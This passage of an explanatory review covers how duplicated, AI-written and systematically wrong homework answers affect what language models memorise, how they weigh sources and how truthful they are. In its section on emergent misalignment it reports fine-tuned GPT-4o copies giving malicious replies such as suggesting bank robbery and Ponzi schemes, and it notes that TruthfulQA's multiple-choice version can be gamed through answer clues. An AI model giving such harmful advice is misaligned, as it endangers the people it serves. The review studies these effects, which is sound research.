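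A model has memorised a passage if it can reproduce it word for word, and research from 2022 tied this closely to repetition. Lee and colleagues found that removing repeated passages cut verbatim memorisation about tenfold, according to *Merlin* (2026), a paper on deduplication. Carlini and colleagues found that memorisation grew with the logarithm of the number of copies, so going from 10 copies to 100 added about as much as going from 1 to 10. A 2025 review, *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs*, describes other work from 2022 in which memorisation rose more than proportionally with the number of copies and models rarely memorised text with few copies. These results come from different experiments, so they can't reliably tell us exactly how many copies of a homework answer lead a model to memorise it.

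*Merlin* cites a 2024 finding that near copies add about 0.8 times as much to memorisation as exact copies do. At that rate, removing only exact copies leaves much of the memorisation in place. It is unclear whether the figure holds for thoroughly reworded answers.

Work from 2026 has examined why repetition has these effects. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* followed repeated and rare passages through the training of the open Pythia models. Updates from other training text tended to undo what the models had learned from the repeated passages. The models partly forgot these passages between appearances, which explains why they needed so many copies to memorise them. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* found that counts of exact and near copies accounted for most memorisation in datasets with a lot of duplication.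 Those experiments were on fine-tuning small models, so applying the result to pretraining is an inference.

Repetition can also make a model worse overall. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) separates the effect of repetition from the effect of having a smaller amount of distinct text, and attributes the harm to a distorted mix of training data. It also cites an argument that larger models treat more documents as duplicates. If so, a reworded answer that MinHash classifies as new may act more like a repeat as models grow.

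*FictionalQA* (2025) summarises research in which models did better on knowledge tests when the people or things concerned appeared more often in the training text. Too much repetition made models worse overall, and larger models memorised text after fewer repeats. Since the training loss treats true and false text alike, repetition probably also helps a model recall a copied mistake. But none of this work tested whether a model trained on twenty pages with the same wrong homework answer would give that answer to a reworded question, and a model that can recite a passage won't necessarily use it to answer a question.

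### AI-written answers

Since late 2022, people have also been able to paste answers from a language model. Stack Overflow banned ChatGPT answers five days after ChatGPT was released. *Where Language-Model Vocabulary Rose on Stack Exchange* (Liu, 2026) reports that the site's moderators said these answers read well, were often wrong and arrived faster than volunteers could check them. The ban was still in force in July 2026, when Stack Overflow's *Policy* (2026) covered all generative AI, even when members used it only to reword their own answers.

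Other sites in the network make their own rules. *UQ* (2025), a paper on testing models with unsolved questions, reports that in August 2025 the Mathematics site and the science fiction and fantasy site prohibited AI-generated content, while Physics, History and Cryptography allowed it with proper attribution. Brainly itself added AI answers in 2023. The company behind Stack Exchange has also experimented with them, according to DevClass' *Stack Exchange dabbles with AI answers*. Its AI projects have met resistance, and *Productivity gain, community strain* (Scholtz, Griva and colleagues, 2026) mentions a moderator strike and vandalism of content.

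AI-written answers are hard to count. Liu searched 3.8 million answers on 170 Stack Exchange sites, excluding Stack Overflow, for 56 words that language models overuse, such as "crucial" and "ensure". From the second quarter of 2023 to March 2024, the share of answers containing these words was about 14% above its earlier trend. Among 1,000 comparison lists of ordinary words with similar frequency, the largest rise was about 7%. The rise in the overused words was about 29% on the third of sites where members edited their answers least, and there was no rise on the third where they edited most.

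The 14% is the relative rise in the share of answers containing any of the 56 words. Only 5.6% of answers did before, so the rise amounts to about one extra answer in a hundred. It doesn't show how many answers a model wrote, because an AI-written answer may contain none of the words, and a person who reads a lot of AI text may start using some of them.

Other estimates vary widely. An earlier study estimated that AI wrote about 2.5% of Reddit posts between 2022 and mid-2024, and roughly 40% of what *Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) calls "news contributions" on Medium and Quora. The 40% figure depends on an automatic detector and covers an odd category of text, so it may not apply to ordinary Quora answers. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) found no extra build-up of AI text in answers in Reddit's informational communities, although one of its detectors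 could not reliably tell AI comments from human ones. In *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production* (2026), researchers had GPT-3.5 answer 54,575 Stack Overflow questions and measured how closely members' answers resembled its replies. They treat a close resemblance as consistent with AI help but not as proof of it.

When a crawler collects these answers, a later model trains on an earlier model's output. DevClass cites Rice University research concluding that repeating this cycle without enough fresh human data makes models lose quality or diversity. That finding concerns whole training sets. Nobody appears to have measured how much AI-written text from answer sites has entered a corpus or how it affected the resulting model. The effect on any one question could resemble that of the reworded copies of "100 m". If many people ask the same model the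 same question and post its replies, one mistake can appear in many threads, worded slightly differently each time, and MinHash would miss most of the copies.

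## What a model learns when a question has right and wrong answers

Copying can make one student's mistake look like the work of nine people. But even when nobody copies, the answers to a question often contradict each other, and a model trains on all of them. Suppose a corpus contains ten people's answers to the same homework question, four correct and six wrong. The model's answer then depends on whether the six wrong ones agree.

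If nothing else in the text helps predict which answer comes next, the pretraining loss is lowest when the model gives each answer a probability equal to its frequency. If the correct answer appears 40% of the time, a model that does this perfectly gives it a probability of 40%, whatever the wrong answers are.

| | Six different wrong answers | Six identical wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct answer | 40% | 40% |
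| Probability of the likeliest wrong answer | 10% | 60% |
| Samples that are wrong | 60% | 60% |
| Likeliest answer | Correct | Wrong |

If a program samples from the model, picking answers at random according to these probabilities, it will be wrong 60% of the time in both cases. If it always takes the likeliest answer, which is called greedy decoding, it will always be right in the first case and always wrong in the second. A setting called temperature, written $\tau$, covers the range in between. It changes each probability $p_i$ to

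$$p_i' = \frac{p_i^{1/\tau}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/\tau}}.$$

A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and a temperature near 0 results in greedy decoding. If we treat each answer as a single token, a temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them. The correct answer's probability, initially 40% in both cases, rises to 73% in the first case and falls to 31% in the second.

The correct answer only has to be more common than the most common wrong answer, even if most answers are wrong. Six people who share a misconception therefore do more harm than six people who make different mistakes.

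### When a model does better than its sources

*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves a general version of this. With unlimited data and a randomly chosen source for each example, the ideal learner reproduces the average of its sources, so its ordinary samples are on average no better than the best source. Lowering the sampling temperature works like a majority vote among the sources, which can do better than any single source.

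The team tested this by training small models on chess games from the site Lichess, keeping only players below a certain rating. At a temperature close to zero, models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at about 1500. A model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not exceed 1500. Its training games had less varied moves in common positions, so the team suspects the vote had fewer scattered blunders to cancel.

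Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, ran a test that more closely resembles an answer site. They simulated experts who wrote paragraphs about fictional people and places. Each expert knew only 20% of the facts and had a randomly chosen error for each of the rest. After fine-tuning on text from 100 such experts, the small model GPT-2 completed more than 80% of the facts correctly with greedy decoding, but close to 20% with ordinary sampling. These results correspond to the first column of the table above, but were measured in a trained model.

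Abreu and colleagues made the errors independent, but they point out that real non-experts often share misconceptions. They suggest that a model can still do well if people write mostly about what they know. In a second experiment, each expert knew 1% or 10% of the facts but wrote more often about the familiar ones. With enough experts the model became almost perfectly accurate, but it did worse when experts wrote outside their subjects. The description of the method suggests that each expert's errors were still chosen separately, so the result may not apply to a belief that most people get wrong. It does suggest that models could become less accurate by learning from sites with schemes like the one on Yahoo Answers, which gave members two points for any answer, whether or not they knew the subject.

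### Training on correct and incorrect solutions

In these experiments, a correct answer won because it had the most votes. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) tested whether training also favours correct answers for reasons other than their frequency. A program wrote 5,000 mathematics problems with worked solutions in English. Each problem appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one corpus the errors were random, such as a step that turns 6x + 15 − 4x into 2x + 11. In another, a single false rule produced every error for a given type of problem. For example, the rule for multiplying out brackets was a(b + c) = ab + c.

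The models trained from scratch on nothing else, and the main ones were tiny by current standards, at 3.5 to 86 million parameters. For each problem Krestnikov listed every wrong solution that the error-making program could have written, about twelve on average for random errors, and calculated

$$\text{share} = \frac{c}{c + w_1 + w_2 + \dots + w_n},$$

where $c$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct solution and $w_1$ to $w_n$ are the probabilities it gives to the wrong ones.

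A model that only reproduces frequencies gives equal probability to the two solutions it saw and none to the rest. The correct solution therefore gets exactly 50%, however many errors were possible. This is the null value, expected if training does not favor correct answers.

| Parameters | Share, random errors | Share, one consistent rule | Pairwise test, random errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 43.5% | 71.7% |
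| 12 million | 31.6% | 45.8% | 84.1% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 46.4% | 89.2% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 48.8% | 87.4% |

At 86 million parameters, the correct solution's share of the probability was 59.0% against random errors, nine points more than its frequency explains. Smaller models showed no preference for it. Small models also give some probability to solutions they have never seen, so their very low figures don't mean that they favoured errors, and could hide a small preference for the correct solution. On a related corpus with no wrong solutions, the correct solution's share was only 64.1% in the smallest model, compared with 99.7% in the largest. On a second corpus, where each problem appeared either solved correctly or solved wrongly, the preference was already present at 12 million parameters and reached 59.4% at 86 million.

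When the false solutions followed one consistent rule, the correct solution had no advantage at any size. The figures in the table are slightly below 50% because the false solutions were a little shorter, and shorter text tends to get a higher probability. When Krestnikov compared only solutions of equal length, the figures rose to between 46.7% and 49.3%.

The last column shows the usual test for this, which compares the correct answer with one wrong answer and counts how often the correct one is more likely. A model can pass this test just by spreading its errors across several wrong answers. In the first case of the ten-answer example, the correct answer has 40% and each wrong one has 10%, so the correct answer wins every comparison even though the wrong answers total 60%. At 86 million parameters, the correct answer was 37.4 points above chance on the pairwise test but 9.0 points above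 chance by share, so the pairwise result was about four times too large.

Spreading errors across different wrong answers still matters when only the model's most likely answer is used. With greedy decoding, the largest models solved 52.8% of test problems after training with random errors and 35.5% after training with errors that followed a consistent rule.

Krestnikov has withdrawn most of the explanation based on compression, though the word is still in the paper's title. Predicting text well is mathematically equivalent to compressing it. A consistent rule takes little room to store, whereas random errors have to be memorised one by one, so the original idea was that training favours whichever set of answers compresses better. If so, models should favour correct answers more strongly when the errors are more complicated. Going from one false rule to two, with a random choice between them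 for each problem, raised the smallest model's pairwise score from 47% to 79%, and an earlier version of the paper relied on this jump. But the correct share barely changed, going from 47.9% to 47.8%. In another test, a single false rule used a table of between 1 and 64 constants. The correct share at 86 million parameters fell from 55.6% with one constant to 51.3% with 64, whereas it should have risen if the original idea were right.

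The 55.6% result is also an exception to the main finding, since a false rule with one constant is as consistent as a rule can be. This rule changed only the first multiplication and left the rest of the solution correct, but Krestnikov has not tested any explanation for why it lost.

Predictability seems to matter more than complexity. In a later experiment, with models of 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, the wrong answers were made by adding one of ten fixed amounts to the correct product. When the last digit of a number in the problem determined the amount, the models could learn the pattern, and the correct share fell to between 43% and 45%. Against random errors, it was between 54% and 57%. A share below 50% could mean that the models had moved towards the errors or become less sure of the correct answer, and the saved results don't show which. The correct answer was still more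 likely than the wrong one the pattern selected, by about 65% to 35% in the 474-million-parameter models.

Krestnikov also varied how common the errors were. When 60% of solutions followed the consistent false rule, the same proportion as in the ten-answer example, the smallest model gave the false solution the higher probability in 72% of pairs. When 80% followed it, that figure rose to 90%. Random errors were much less damaging. When there were four random errors for every correct solution, the correct solution's share was still 36.1% in the 86-million-parameter models, compared with the 20% expected from frequency alone.

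All this evidence comes from one author, Krestnikov, who used mostly artificial mathematics and makes no claims about commercial models. One test used Wikipedia paragraphs in which a program had replaced names consistently, turning every "France" into "Japan", and training did not favour the true version there either. A real corpus has much more correct text that could expose a false rule. There is a hint of this in the paper, where mixing in some correct problems of other kinds raised the pairwise score on differentiation from 35% to 56%, though the gain shrank when the added portion was larger.

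Errors may also do less damage to a model that has already learned a lot. *Shape of Thought* (2025) fine-tuned models on worked solutions and replaced some with badly flawed ones containing invented formulas and false lemmas. Replacing a quarter of the solutions lowered accuracy by 5 percentage points, and replacing all of them lowered it by 9. These results come from fine-tuning, so they may not hold for pretraining, which is much longer.

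### TruthfulQA and popular misconceptions

Well before these experiments, *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tested whether models repeat mistakes that many people make. Lin and colleagues called such answers imitative falsehoods, meaning false answers that the training text makes likely. One example is "If you crack your knuckles a lot, you may develop arthritis." GPT-3's wrong answer of 14812 to 1241 × 123 doesn't count as an imitative falsehood, because the model got it wrong by not having learned to multiply large numbers.

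The team wrote questions that some people would answer wrongly and tested them on GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020. They dropped the ones it consistently got right, which left 437, and then wrote 380 more without testing them. An answer counted as truthful if it contained nothing false, so "no comment" passed. The team therefore gave each answer a separate score for how informative it was.

The best model, GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. Only 21% of the model's answers were both true and informative, compared with 87% of the person's.

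Larger models generally did worse. Asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 answered "You smash a mirror." The largest answered that you would have seven years of bad luck. The example suggests that the small models' advantage came partly from vague answers. But larger models also did worse when they had to choose between prepared answers, where vagueness could not help.

The team thought that larger models learn their training text better, including its popular mistakes. But the team had chosen many of the questions because GPT-3 failed on them, so the result could instead have come from odd wording that confused that model. Several checks make this less likely. A different family of models, which the team had not used to choose questions, showed the same trend. Rewording the questions made little difference. When the team changed one to three words so that a question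 no longer touched on a misconception, larger models did better than smaller ones. *Inverse Scaling* (2023), a study of tasks on which larger models do worse, also classed the result as unwanted imitation. The evidence is still indirect, because it rests on these comparisons and not on counts of each falsehood in the training text.

Later criticism concerned the multiple-choice version. TurnTrout (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, calculated that simple rules could score 79.6% without seeing the questions. One rule is that if two options mean the same thing, neither can be the only correct one. Lin and colleagues then released a version with two options per question, but its answers also contain clues. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, trained a simple classifier on six features of the answers, such as length, hedging and the number of negations. It picked out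 true answers with 68.9% accuracy, again without the questions. According to the paper's project page, 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. Some of this difference is expected, since the right reply to a question about a myth is often "no". These criticisms don't affect the original 58%, which came from answers the model wrote itself.

TruthfulQA scores are an imprecise measure of how good current models are. Namjoo and colleagues report that recent models come close to the human score on the two-option version, but the clues in the answers make that less impressive. They also cite a public leaderboard on which the best score in May 2026 was 66.9%, achieved by Granite 3.3 8B. Because that is a small model, the leaderboard is a poor guide to the strongest models.

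Other tests suggest that the old pattern has largely disappeared from finished assistants. *MRI-Eval* (2026), a test of knowledge about medical scanners, has ten questions built around misconceptions. Five models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, got between eight and ten right. Four of the five missed the same question. A shared misconception in the training text could explain this, but the question may just be hard.

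Questions from real people can be trickier because they often assume something false. *MedRedFlag* (2026) studied real health questions that contain false assumptions. GPT-5 addressed the false assumption 88% of the time but also went along with it 73% of the time, so many replies must have done both.

A base model may still make these errors even when the finished assistant doesn't. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) notes that base models can reproduce mistakes from their training text and that post-training reduces some of them, particularly common misconceptions. Developers know about famous myths and can train against them, but they are less likely to do so for a mistake that students often make in one kind of algebra problem.

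### Which homework errors are random

Some errors on homework sites are scattered. People mistype numbers, lose minus signs and misread questions. If someone halves 20 × 5 on the car question and writes 40 m, few others will make the same slip. But anyone who mistakenly uses the constant-speed formula will get 100 m.

Research on education suggests that this second kind is common. *MalruleLib* (2026), a collection of faulty mathematical procedures, traces the idea to Brown and Burton (1978), who argued that many wrong answers come from following a coherent but incorrect procedure. For example, some students think that 0.29 is larger than 0.3 because 29 is larger than 3. Such misconceptions persist despite teaching, according to *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (2025). Ross and Andreas (2025), in *Learning to Make MISTAKEs*, also trace wrong answers to misconceptions that students share.

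Liu et al. (2026), in *Misconception Acquisition Dynamics in Large Language Models*, list false rules from an older study of algebra. Four of them apply to multiplying out 3(2x + 5):

| What the student does | Result |
|---|---|
| Multiplies both terms by 3 (correct) | 6x + 15 |
| Multiplies only the first term | 6x + 5 |
| Multiplies only the second term | 2x + 15 |
| Adds 3 instead of multiplying | 2x + 8 |
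| Multiplies both terms by 3 twice | 18x + 45 |

Krestnikov used the first false rule, so students really do make at least one of the artificial errors that training failed to filter out. But students don't all follow the same false rule. If three of the six wrong answers were 6x + 5 and the other three results appeared once each, the correct answer would still be the most likely, by four to three. Systematic errors do the most harm when one misconception dominates, as it may on the car question.

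The decimal mistake shows that a false rule can also persist because it often gives students the right answer. Comparing the digits after the point as whole numbers works for 0.45 and 0.23 but fails for 0.29 and 0.3. The numbers in the question determine when the rule fails. This resembles the experiment in which a digit selected the error, so a model could probably learn the pattern, although nobody appears to have tested this with real homework answers.

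Nobody seems to have counted how many of the errors on Brainly or similar sites are systematic. Studies of misconceptions mostly look at students doing assigned work, whereas people on answer sites choose which questions to answer. They may skip questions they know confuse them but answer ones where they hold a firm misconception, because they think they are right. Posted errors could therefore be more systematic than classroom errors.

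The form of the question also affects whether wrong answers agree. A calculation can have many wrong answers, but a true-or-false question has only one. If six out of ten people get it wrong, all six give the same answer, even if they were only guessing.

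## How a model learns which sources to trust

In the ten-answer example, nothing in the text helped predict which answer came next, so a model could do no better than reproduce the frequencies. Real pages usually contain clues. Someone who writes "plz help, car going 20 m/s brakes and stops in 5 sec, how far??" has probably posted on a homework site. A page that reads "Exercise 14. A car decelerates uniformly from 20 m/s and comes to rest after 5 s. Find the distance it travels" probably comes from a textbook. The physics is the same, but the people who answer the two versions make mistakes at different rates. A model can lower its loss by learning this difference and predicting answers accordingly.

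Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, give a formula for a simplified corpus that mixes two sources, Wikipedia and Reddit:

$$P(w \mid c) = \sum_{s} P(s \mid c)\, P(w \mid c, s)$$

Here $w$ is the next token, $c$ is the text so far and $s$ is the source. Each term in the sum multiplies the probability of a source, given the text so far, by the probability of the next token if the text comes from that source.

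Suppose 40% of homework-site answers to the car question are "50 m", 95% of textbook answers are "50 m", and all the others are "100 m". If the careless wording makes a homework site 90% likely and a textbook 10% likely, the probability of "50 m" is 0.9 × 0.40 + 0.1 × 0.95, or 45.5%. If the formal wording reverses those odds, the probability rises to 89.5%. With greedy decoding, the same base model would get the careless version wrong and the formal version right.

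These percentages are invented, but Krestnikov's small models did learn to use a digit in the problem to predict the error. "Trust" is a loose word for this, because training rewards the model for predicting a forum's mistakes as much as a textbook's correct answers. The model's knowledge of sources helps only when the prompt looks like the start of a reliable page.

### The persona hypothesis

Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, extended this idea from single sources to groups of authors. They suggested that authors who are usually right share features, such as a formal style, and called such a group a truthful persona. They hypothesized that a model infers from the context which group is writing and continues the text as that group would. It can do this only if the truthful authors in its training text resemble each other.

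If so, the model's internal state should show whether an answer will be true before the model writes it. The team gave TruthfulQA questions to Alpaca, an early instruction-tuned model, and trained a simple classifier on its internal activations while it processed each question. The best classifier predicted whether the coming answer would be truthful with an F1 score of about 65%, which was better than guessing. F1 combines how many cases a classifier finds with how often it is right about them. This is fairly weak support, since a classifier that only recognised trick questions would also beat guessing. The team thought the classifier was probably detecting the question's style or a false assumption in it.

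In a second test, the researchers fine-tuned Alpaca on 80% of the TruthfulQA questions, then tested it on the rest, which concerned unrelated facts, and on a separate set of questions about misconceptions.

| Fine-tuning data | Truthful on TruthfulQA (automatic judge) | Truthful on TruthfulQA (human judges) | Truthful on other misconceptions (human judges) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0% | 31.7% | 54.2% |
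| True answers | 74.4% | 58.0% | 59.4% |
| False answers | 9.8% | 6.7% | 30.7% |
| Ordinary trivia | 24.4% | 15.2% | 45.3% |

A model can't learn anything about the climate from the fact that blood type has no influence on personality, so Joshi and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning had switched Alpaca to a truthful persona it already had. But they acknowledge that "no" is often the right answer in TruthfulQA and that a model could learn to answer "no" from the examples, which is a simpler explanation for part of the gain. On the separate questions, the gain from training on true answers was only about five points, well within the margin of error. The drop after training on false answers was much larger than the margin, so the evidence that untruthfulness spreads is stronger than the evidence that truthfulness does.

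In the third experiment, the team tested the training data directly by training small models from scratch on arithmetic equations, each labelled with the name of an invented author. Every operation had a true meaning and a false one. In one corpus, some authors nearly always used the true meaning and others nearly always used the false one. In the other, each author used the true meaning for some operations and the false one for others. The models then had to continue equations by authors whose work on one operation they had never seen.

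With the first corpus, the models predicted that a reliable author would be right about the new operation too. With the second, they predicted that the most reliable author would be wrong, because the most similar author in the training data had been wrong about it. So a model can learn which authors are generally reliable only if the same authors tend to be right across subjects. That might be true of textbooks, but it is less likely to be true of a general answer site, where someone may know a lot about engines and very little about medicine.

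The models also computed both answers before giving one. Classifiers could read the true answer from the internal activations at least 91% of the time and the false one at least 79% of the time, whichever kind of author the equation named. If large models work the same way, they may learn a mistake from a homework site without losing the correct answer. But the toy models had the advantage that every author's name was written out and that the true and false answers were equally easy to compute.

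A page's reliability may also affect how much a model learns from it. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter model on statements that gave famous people code names. Each statement began with one of two random tags. Statements with the first tag agreed with the other training text, and those with the second contradicted it. The team then trained the model on new statements, all consistent with the test questions. The model answered questions about the new code names better when the statements had the first tag.

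The difference was small but statistically significant, and it first became noticeable in models with a billion parameters. But on one test, statements with a completely new tag did better than those with the reliable tag, and the team could not explain why. The data were artificial, and it is unclear whether a website's name or style works like a tag during ordinary pretraining.

### Junk text and stored facts

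Poor text can do harm even if it contains no errors, because a model can store only a limited amount of factual knowledge. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much models store by training them on biographies of invented people, with details such as a birthday and an employer. When each fact appeared 100 times in training, in varying words, the models stored about 1 bit of knowledge per parameter.

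The researchers then filled seven-eighths of the training text with "junk" biographies of 100 million other invented people, most of whom appeared no more than once. The useful facts still appeared 100 times each, but the models stored about a twentieth as much from them. A model with 100 million parameters would store roughly 5 million bits instead of 100 million. More repetition made up for much of the loss. When the useful facts appeared 300 times, the models stored about a third of what they had stored from 100 appearances without junk, and with 1,000 appearances they stored about three-quarters.

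Adding a special token to the start of every useful document reduced the 20-fold loss to a twofold one. When each fact appeared 300 times, the token eliminated the loss. The models received no explicit signal that the token marked useful text. They presumably learned this because facts after the token recurred and were worth storing, while facts in the junk almost never recurred. Allen-Zhu and Li suggested that starting each web page with its domain name, such as wikipedia.org, would have a similar effect.

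The 20-fold figure measures the effect of junk that contradicted nothing, so it doesn't show how much harm wrong answers do. When the junk described only the same 1,000 people repeatedly, it did no harm. The junk that did harm most resembles the huge number of homework questions whose specific numbers never appear again. A popular misconception is more like the repetitive junk, except that it is false.

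### Web addresses and other labels

In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) tried the suggestion on real web text. For the first 90% of training, they put each page's domain name before its text. They excluded the name from the loss, so the models learned to use it without being trained to predict it. For the last 10%, they used pages without the added domain names.

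A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7% on ten tests, compared with 55.7% for ordinary training. An ordinary model needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7%, so the labels cut the data needed by a third. A model that skipped the final plain stage and saw labels throughout training averaged only 50.3% when tested without them. The team ran each experiment once because of the cost, so small differences between versions may not mean much.

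Replacing each domain name with a random string worked just as well. A random string carries no information about a site's reputation, so the benefit apparently came from identifying which pages belonged together. But the models did learn something about what each site was like. On a test of common-sense questions, the score was 60.9% when the address of the trivia site Fact Monster came before the question, 53.6% with the address of 4chan, an anonymous message board known for offensive posts, and 54.7% with no address.

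Later results are mixed. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) found that a model trained with full web addresses performed as well after 60 billion tokens as an ordinarily trained model did after 100 billion. But the gain appeared only when the test prompt included five worked examples, and adding quality scores to the addresses cancelled it. They also failed to reproduce the result of Gao and colleagues, possibly because they used different data and tests.

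Quality scores did not help on their own in that study, but they had been rounded to whole numbers. *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) used scores at least ten times finer and got about the same saving as with web addresses. The scores rated how educational a page was, not whether it was correct. The corpus excluded pages that scored below 3 out of 5, so neither study shows what labels do for the worst pages.

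Labels can even make a model worse at recognising a source. In *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) trained models on strings of symbols generated from 32 artificial grammars, with and without labels for the grammar. They then gave the models the start of an unlabelled string and counted how often the models finished it grammatically.

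| Symbols in the prompt | No labels in training | Partial labels | Full labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 81.0% | 7.2% | 0.0% |
| 10 | 83.4% | 88.4% | 74.0% |
| 25 | 81.6% | 87.8% | 83.0% |
| 50 | 83.4% | 85.6% | 82.4% |

A model that is often given the source has less need to learn to infer it from a few symbols. With longer prompts, though, partial labels helped. This could explain why web addresses helped only on prompts with worked examples, although real text is much messier than these grammars.

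In *KoCo*, Li, Cai and Shen (2026) ran the most relevant test for answer sites. They labelled web pages by source, type of content and how quickly the information would go out of date, then continued pretraining a 1.6-billion-parameter model on the labelled pages. The model scored 36.6% on TruthfulQA without a label, 35.4% with a label for a Reddit discussion and 40.4% with one for an official FAQ. These differences fit the idea that models learn which sources to trust, but the Reddit label lowered the score by only about one point. The labels also varied in more than the reliability of the source. An official FAQ looks a lot like TruthfulQA, so its format may have helped as much as its reliability.

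Some developers now label their training data. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a report on a large open model, describes starting each training example with its content type, language, domain and source. In experiments on news text, *MAPLE* (2026) found a modest but consistent benefit from keeping such details during pretraining. Most of the information probably came from the web address, which corpus builders lose when they reduce a page to plain text.

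Even a clear label in the prompt doesn't stop a model from using a bad source. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models conflicting information labeled by source. The models preferred governments and newspapers to individuals and social media, but repeating the less credible claim could reverse the preference. *The SMeL Test* (2025) instructed models to ignore untrustworthy sources and say "I don't know" if they had nothing better. Every model failed more than 35% of the time, and most repeated the untrustworthy information nearly every time. Their better results on another task suggested that they could tell the sources apart. Both studies tested text in the prompt, and pretraining may work differently.

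### When wrong answers affect other behaviour

If a model sorts its training text by kind of author, training it on wrong answers might teach it to write like a bad author in general. Researchers have found this in fine-tuning, where training on one narrow kind of bad example leads to harmful behaviour on unrelated subjects. They call this emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 by fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on insecure code.

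*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) extended the experiment to wrong answers in eight subjects, including mathematics, science, health and car maintenance. For each subject, GPT-4o wrote 6,000 questions with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. The researchers fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on each set and gave them 44 unrelated prompts. They counted a reply as misaligned if it showed malicious intent towards people or promoted something illegal or unethical. When asked for quick ways to make money, a copy trained on wrong car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

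Wrong answers in every subject had this effect, and correct answers did not. Subtle errors did slightly more damage than obvious ones. The team found a pattern of activity inside the model that was associated with toxic characters and was stronger in the misaligned copies. Strengthening this pattern made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned copies behave better. This is more direct evidence for personas than the Alpaca experiments, because the team changed the suspected cause and the behaviour changed with it.

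A few hundred examples of bad advice can be enough to misalign a model. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the open model OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 pieces of wrong or unsafe career advice, after which about 45% of its replies to unrelated prompts were misaligned. A random 5% of the advice, about 300 examples, had at least as strong an effect. Some examples mattered much more than others. Removing the fifth that the team estimated to be most influential lowered the rate to about 40%, while removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%. Removing the fifth that a safety classifier rated most harmful made no significant difference, so a filter for obviously harmful answers could miss the most influential ones.

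There are good reasons to doubt that wrong homework answers have the same effect in pretraining. In the main fine-tuning experiments, every answer was bad, and each one appeared as the assistant's own reply. A pretraining corpus mixes good and bad answers by millions of people, and a model can associate a mistake with a careless student without changing how it later behaves as an assistant. Wang and colleagues also found that the result of training on mixed data depended on the share of wrong answers.

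The effect also depends on who wrote the answers. A model told to give wrong answers is bad in a very consistent way, whereas people on homework sites are mostly trying to help. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models on text written by people, broad misalignment appeared only if the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original was already slightly misaligned. Training on 200 harmless examples also completely removed the misalignment caused by insecure code, and a pretrained model goes through far more later training than that.

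*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compared four models with different pretraining data and found that the data affected how misaligned they were to begin with, but all four became misaligned after fine-tuning on bad advice. Pretraining may supply the range of authors a model can imitate, and later training may select among them. If so, homework sites would add more examples of careless authors without making the model careless by default, though this is an inference from the fine-tuning results.

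### A page without its site name or votes

The car page entered the corpus without its site name, star ratings or verified mark. A model could probably still recognise many homework pages by their spelling, greetings and muddled questions. The grammar experiment suggests that training on plain text makes a model better at using short clues. Telling good answers from bad ones on the same page is harder, because both come from the same site and follow the same question. The text usually lacks the facts about answerers and community reactions that helped Le, Shah and Choi's program most. Where two answers look equally reliable, the model again relies on how often each appears.

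The wording of the question can also mislead a model about the source. Students often copy exercises straight from a textbook, and the question on the car page reads like one. The phrase "Hope this helps!" points to a homework site, but it comes after the wrong answer, "100", so it can't affect that prediction. With the invented percentages from the start of this section, a model that assigns a 90% probability to the source being a textbook gives "100" a probability of 10.5% and receives a penalty of about 2.3. If the site's name came first and identified a homework site for certain, the probability would be 60% and the penalty about 0.5. The unlabelled page would therefore push the model harder towards the wrong answer in a context that looks like a textbook.

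## Confident wording and calibrated probabilities

The wrong reply on the car page shows no sign of doubt. A model that learned from many such pages could state its guesses as flatly as its well-founded answers, or it could assign wrong answers too high a probability. Suppose a model gives "100" a probability of 60% and "50" a probability of 40%. With greedy decoding it writes "It travels 100 m", the same sentence it would write if the probability of "100" were 99%. The wording doesn't reveal the probability, so researchers have to study the two separately.

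### Certainty and doubt on Stack Exchange

Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023), in *Navigating the Grey Area*, made the best-known attempt to connect the way a model responds to confident wording with an answer site. They gave OpenAI's GPT models trivia questions, each followed by a phrase that introduced the answer, as in "What is the capital of France? I think it's". They tried fifty such phrases on four sets of questions.

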